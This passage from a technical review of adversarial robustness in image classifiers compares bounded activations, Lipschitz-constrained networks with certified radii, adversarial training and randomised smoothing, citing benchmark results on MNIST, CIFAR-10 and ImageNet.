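Their stability argument compares two upper limits on the change in a network's output. With ordinary units, the limit is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and the size of the perturbation. With bounded units, it is t‖1‖, where 1 is a vector of ones, and this does not depend on the weights. But t‖1‖ is the length of the change when every unit goes from 0 to t, so this limit cannot guarantee that a label stays the same. For 100 units and t = 1, the limit is 10, however small the perturbation.

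In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the defence from its description and applied their existing ℓ2 attack unchanged. The attack produced the chosen wrong label for every image. The table gives the average length of the perturbations it needed.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded units | 2.14 | 0.58 |
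| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Bounding the units increased the required perturbation by about 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. Noise accounted for almost all the benefit of the combined defence.

Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2023) tested much lower caps on small MNIST networks in *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?* Capping the second hidden layer at 0.01 raised accuracy from 9.47% to 89.61% under ten steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.1, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the capped network's accuracy to 8.07%. A cap of 1 gave no protection even from PGD.

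The value of such a cap matters only relative to the weights around it. A unit capped at 0.01 computes the same function as a unit capped at 1 whose incoming weights and constant are 100 times larger and whose outgoing weights are 100 times smaller. The lower cap must therefore act through training or through the gradients available to the attack. Sooksatra and colleagues provide evidence that it acts through the gradients. They ran PGD until the gradient reached zero and treated a short distance to that point as a sign of robustness because the attack could go no further, which describes gradient masking. They also found that the flat part of the capped unit hinders training, and did not expect the method to work on larger datasets without additional techniques.

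### The case for unbounded outputs

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2018) argued for the opposite design in *Unbounded Output Networks for Classification*. They replaced softmax with output units that had no upper limit, and used a squared-error loss to train the correct class's output towards a large target. They tested three networks, each with 2,000 hidden units, against the fast gradient sign method on MNIST.

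| Network | Accuracy at a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Unbounded outputs, target of 2,000 | 76.8% |
| Unbounded outputs, target of 1 | 42.7% |
| Softmax and cross-entropy | 17.8% |

At a budget of 0.25, the network with the target of 2,000 still had 52.94% accuracy, compared with 0.58% for softmax. Elfwing and colleagues attributed this to a wider safety margin, which they calculated by dividing the difference between the top two scores by the length of the correct class's last-layer weight vector. The smallest margin on a correctly classified training image was 10.9 for the network with the target of 2,000 and 0.45 for the softmax network. This calculation doesn't account for how steeply the earlier layers respond to the image, so it doesn't measure how far the image is from the decision boundary.

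The attack results are also unreliable, because accuracy stayed near 50% even at a budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same solid mid-grey, and no classifier could then score much above the 10% expected from guessing. The single-step attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for a large share of the digits.

The squared-error loss is a likely reason. Suppose the correct class's output is 2,003 and the target is 2,000. Raising the output further above the target increases the loss, so an attacker who follows the gradient will increase the correct class's score. The average score for the correct class on training images was 1,999.4, so many images could have been slightly above the target. An attack that lowers the correct class's score relative to that of another chosen class would avoid this, but Elfwing and colleagues did not report one.

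Their networks are also consistent with the idea that a finite optimum helps. The outputs have no upper limit, but the loss is lowest when the correct output is exactly 2,000, so minimizing the loss does not push it higher. The experiment does challenge the idea that logits must be small, but a single-step attack is too weak to settle that question.

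## Limiting how fast the logits change with the input

Capping the logits limits their size but not how quickly they change with the input. Limiting their rate of change is more useful to a defender, because the logit gap then guarantees that the prediction stays the same under every perturbation up to a known length. Gradient masking cannot inflate this guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on any attack.

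### The guaranteed radius

Suppose the map from an image to its logits has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L. A perturbation δ can then move the vector of logits by at most L‖δ‖. The shortest move that closes a gap G between the correct class and a rival lowers the correct logit by G/2 and raises the rival's by G/2. Its length is √(G²/4 + G²/4), or G/√2. The label therefore cannot flip under any perturbation shorter than

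G / (√2 · L)

where G is the gap to the runner-up. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35.

The guaranteed radius is never too large, because L bounds the slope everywhere, whereas the earlier linear estimate used only the slope at the image itself. The radius may still be too small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

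The guarantee means that no change to the input within the guaranteed radius can change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the budget. True robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under an attack.

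Most certificates of this kind use the ℓ2 norm, which makes them look stronger than they are when compared with ℓ∞ results. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. A certificate with a radius of 0.35 covers changes of this kind only up to about 1.6/255 per value.

### What a cap adds to the guarantee

If every logit lies between −γ and γ, no gap can exceed 2γ, so no guaranteed radius can exceed

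2γ / (√2 · L) = √2 · γ / L

With γ = 1 and L = 1, the largest possible radius is 1.41. If L is 1,000 instead, the radius is at most 0.0014, which is smaller than a half-level change in one colour value. If L is unknown, the cap alone gives no guarantee. Lowering γ reduces the largest possible radius unless L falls by at least the same factor.

A slope limit bounds the gaps without a cap. Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, prove that if a network correctly classifies two images from different classes, their gaps add up to at most √2 times the distance between their logit vectors. With L = 1, the logit vectors are no farther apart than the images. For two images 5 apart, the gaps add up to at most 7.07. If each gap is 3.54, each image has a guaranteed radius of 2.5, which puts the boundary exactly halfway between them. Wider gaps still lower the cross-entropy loss,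 but training can no longer widen them by scaling up the last layer.

### Building a network with a known constant

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound too large to be useful for an ordinary network. AlexNet's bound is about 790,000, so even a gap of 10 would guarantee a radius of only 0.000009. The product grows quickly even when each layer's factor is modest. Kanai and colleagues measured an average factor of 4.4 per layer in their capped, adversarially trained network, and ten layers that each magnified changes by that much could together magnify them 2.7 million times.

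Engineers avoid this by giving every layer a constant of at most 1. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, so the simplest method is to divide the weights by that factor. Suppose a matrix doubles vectors in one direction and halves them in another. After the division, it leaves the first unchanged and shrinks the second to a quarter of their length. Ten such layers shrink the second by a factor of about a million, so images that differ only in that direction get almost identical logits.

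Orthogonal matrices solve this problem because they preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

- **A penalty in the loss** on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. This brings W close to orthogonal but does not guarantee it.
- **A formula** that turns any matrix of free parameters θ into an orthogonal one, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. In two dimensions, the result is a rotation by an angle that training can choose freely.
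- **A special update rule** that starts from an orthogonal matrix and moves only to other orthogonal matrices.

The other layers must also preserve distances. A rectified linear unit has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it turns both −1 and −3 into 0, erasing the difference between them. Qian and Wegman replaced it with two outputs, max(0, z) and max(0, −z). Attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite constant because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

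The largest networks of this kind, from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), have up to two billion parameters. Their design follows from a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel at a time and wrap around at the image's edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position instead of using convolutions, and it mixes the channels with matrices that a special update rule keeps orthogonal during training.

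A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is unreliable. The power method, a common way to find a matrix's largest stretching factor, approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. If it underestimated the factor by about 5% in each of 20 layers, the certified radius would be more than 2.5 times as large as it should be. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but an even larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that distance.

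### Fixing the slope and widening the gaps

Logit squeezing shrinks the gaps between logits, so it helps only if the slopes shrink faster. Qian and Wegman instead fixed the slope and made the gaps as large as possible. With a fixed slope, the guaranteed radius is proportional to the gap.

They added a term to the training loss for this purpose:

average of ln(1 − p_y) / c

where p_y is the probability of the correct class after multiplying all logits by a constant c. With two classes, the term equals −ln(1 + e^(cG))/c, which is close to −G for large gaps. Widening a large gap by 0.1 therefore lowers the loss by about 0.1, no matter how wide the gap already is. The incentive from cross-entropy, in contrast, soon fades. The full loss also contains two cross-entropy terms, which keep the network accurate.

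Qian and Wegman limited the slope of each logit separately instead of that of the whole logit vector. Each logit can then change by up to ‖δ‖, so the guaranteed radius is G/2 instead of G/√2. They preferred this version because it made large gaps easier to achieve.

They compared their networks with the adversarially trained ones from Mądry and colleagues, using the Carlini–Wagner attack with different numbers of iterations. They limited the perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 3 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

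| Attack iterations | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, fixed slope | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, fixed slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.5% | 98.7% | 87.1% | 79.2% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 77.6% | 13.9% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 20.3% | 9.4% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 16.0% | 20.1% | 9.0% | 10.1% |

After a million iterations, accuracy on MNIST had fallen to 7.6% for the adversarially trained network and 20.1% for the fixed-slope network. The comparison gives the fixed-slope network an advantage, because Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-slope network was only about one point more accurate under attack, and its clean accuracy was eight points lower. Adding adversarial training to the fixed slope raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack to 20.4%, so the two methods can complement each other.

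A slope limit also makes it harder for a network to memorise wrong labels. When Qian and Wegman randomised 75% of the MNIST training labels, their slope-limited network reached 93.1% test accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the best ordinary network. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that fitting noise requires a steep function.

### How temperature divides up the gaps

Even with the slope fixed, the training loss influences which images get wide gaps between the correct logit and the others. A common loss subtracts an offset m from the correct logit, divides all logits by a temperature t, computes cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. With m = √2·L·ε, the correct class has the largest adjusted logit only if the guaranteed radius exceeds ε.

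An ordinary network can cancel the temperature by learning larger logits, as happened in defensive distillation. A network with a fixed slope cannot, so the temperature changes what it learns. With two classes and no offset, the strength with which the loss pushes a gap wider is

1 / (1 + e^(G/t))

A correctly classified image might have a gap of 0.5 and a misclassified one a gap of −0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the push is 0.0067 for the first and 0.993 for the second, so training focuses almost entirely on the misclassified image. At a temperature of 1, the values are 0.38 and 0.62, so training also keeps widening the gap of the correctly classified image.

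The slope limit makes these aims conflict, because moving the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another. A high temperature therefore raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network by Prach and Lampert, who introduced the temperature into this loss, has 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 (0.42). A LipNeXt network trained without extra data has 85.0% clean accuracy and 43.3% certified accuracy at the same radius. At the smaller radius of 36/255 (0.14), LipNeXt has the higher certified accuracy, 73.2% compared with 64.0%. The two networks also differ in architecture, so temperature may explain only part of the difference.

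### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training limits the effect of perturbations near the training images without a bound on the slope anywhere. It looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and does not guarantee that the finished network is robust.

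The method requires far more computation and data than ordinary training. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), each training iteration with the usual ten PGD steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The best network in that study used 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set.

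Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks and found that ℓ∞ defences had average accuracy losses of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. The networks in each ImageNet comparison had the same architecture, but in more than half of the CIFAR comparisons the architectures were only similar.

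Adversarial training has lasted because much of its measured robustness survives better attacks. Qian and Wegman cite a 2018 review by Athalye and colleagues in which only one of eight recent defences, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, withstood strong attacks. On MNIST, adversarial training also withstood the restarts that defeated logit squeezing. This is probably because the training attack adapts to the network at every step, so any weakness that PGD can find keeps raising the loss until training removes it. Adversarial training shrinks the logit gaps, but it shrinks the slopes more. The protection is much weaker against attacks that use a different norm or a larger budget than the training attack, as the low ℓ2 results for Mądry and colleagues' networks illustrate.

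### A guarantee from averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for any classifier, even one whose logits change quickly with the input. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small shift of the original image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the share of copies given each label barely changes either.

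If the top class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This is again a gap divided by a slope, because smoothing ensures that Φ⁻¹ of each vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. More noise lowers that constant, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

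The classifier can only estimate the vote shares by sampling. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the true share could still be as low as 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 3.8σ. Hu and colleagues say that sampling usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of classifications per image, which has confined most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer. A Lipschitz certificate needs one pass through the network and has no sampling error.

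One advantage of smoothing is that it can use existing classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* treats it as a wrapper around any model. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies it to a pretrained ImageNet classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy, using a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to remove the noise before classification.

### The best figures so far

The table lists leading results from Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench and from the January 2026 LipNeXt paper. The three networks tested with AutoAttack use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network's internal features after training. The CIFAR-10 LipNeXt network has 512 million parameters and was trained with extra synthetic images. The ImageNet rows come from two LipNeXt networks, each with two billion parameters, trained for different radii.

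| Dataset, norm and budget | Evidence | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | Certificate | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 108/255 (0.42) | Certificate | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
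| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | AutoAttack | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | Certificate | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | Certificate | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, so both kinds of robustness still lower accuracy, and certified robustness lowers it much more on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, certified accuracy is over 30 points below accuracy under attack, at a slightly smaller budget. Some of that gap comes from comparing different networks, and some from certificates that underestimate the true radius. Adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed may also contribute.

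The ImageNet certificates also cover only small changes by the standards of the ℓ∞ benchmark. If all 150,528 values of a photograph can change, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers changes of up to about 0.66 pixel levels per value, compared with the benchmark's usual budget of 4.

The highest CIFAR-10 figure in Bunzel's survey, 75.28%, is above the 73.71% of the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard. The rankings probably differ because Bunzel uses AutoAttack alone, whereas RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, to get the best-known estimate of each network's robustness. The newest network in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024.

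Rankings also depend on the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports that moving away from the standard ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 shifted 17 defences by at least five places, and changing the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet shifted all ten defences by at least two places. Other groups of attacks assembled in the same study matched or outperformed AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under ℓ2 and 10 of 13 under ℓ∞, so even the standard AutoAttack figures may be somewhat too high.

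### What scaling can and cannot close

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with scale. They adversarially trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula. For perfect synthetic images, it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are fitted constants.

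The formula suggested that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. A network with 79 million parameters then beat the previous best, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same training compute. A larger run, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, produced the network that scores 73.71%.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. This estimate extrapolates across a factor of nearly a billion and assumes current training methods, so a better method could change it completely.

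To find out why accuracy might level off, three of the researchers classified the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original class unrecognisable or made the image look like another class. Excluding these images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, which leaves the gap at about 17 points.

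The human figure comes from only three people on the same team, who viewed images altered to fool the network. It therefore measures how often those images remain recognisable, not how well people would withstand an attack designed for them. Even so, it indicates that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, because some perturbations within the budget change what a person sees.

Certified accuracy also improves slowly with scale. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide, giving it about 16 times as many parameters. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width, adding layers beyond about 64 did not help. For CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the training data adds about five points of certified accuracy.

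Higher benchmark scores may not make networks classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently. For example, one classifier labelled a picture a lion and the other labelled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

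The four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them agreed with each person. The result does show that none of the four was consistently the more human-like. A better test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These pictures had no perturbation budget, so Reznik and colleagues measured a difference from human vision that robust accuracy does not capture.
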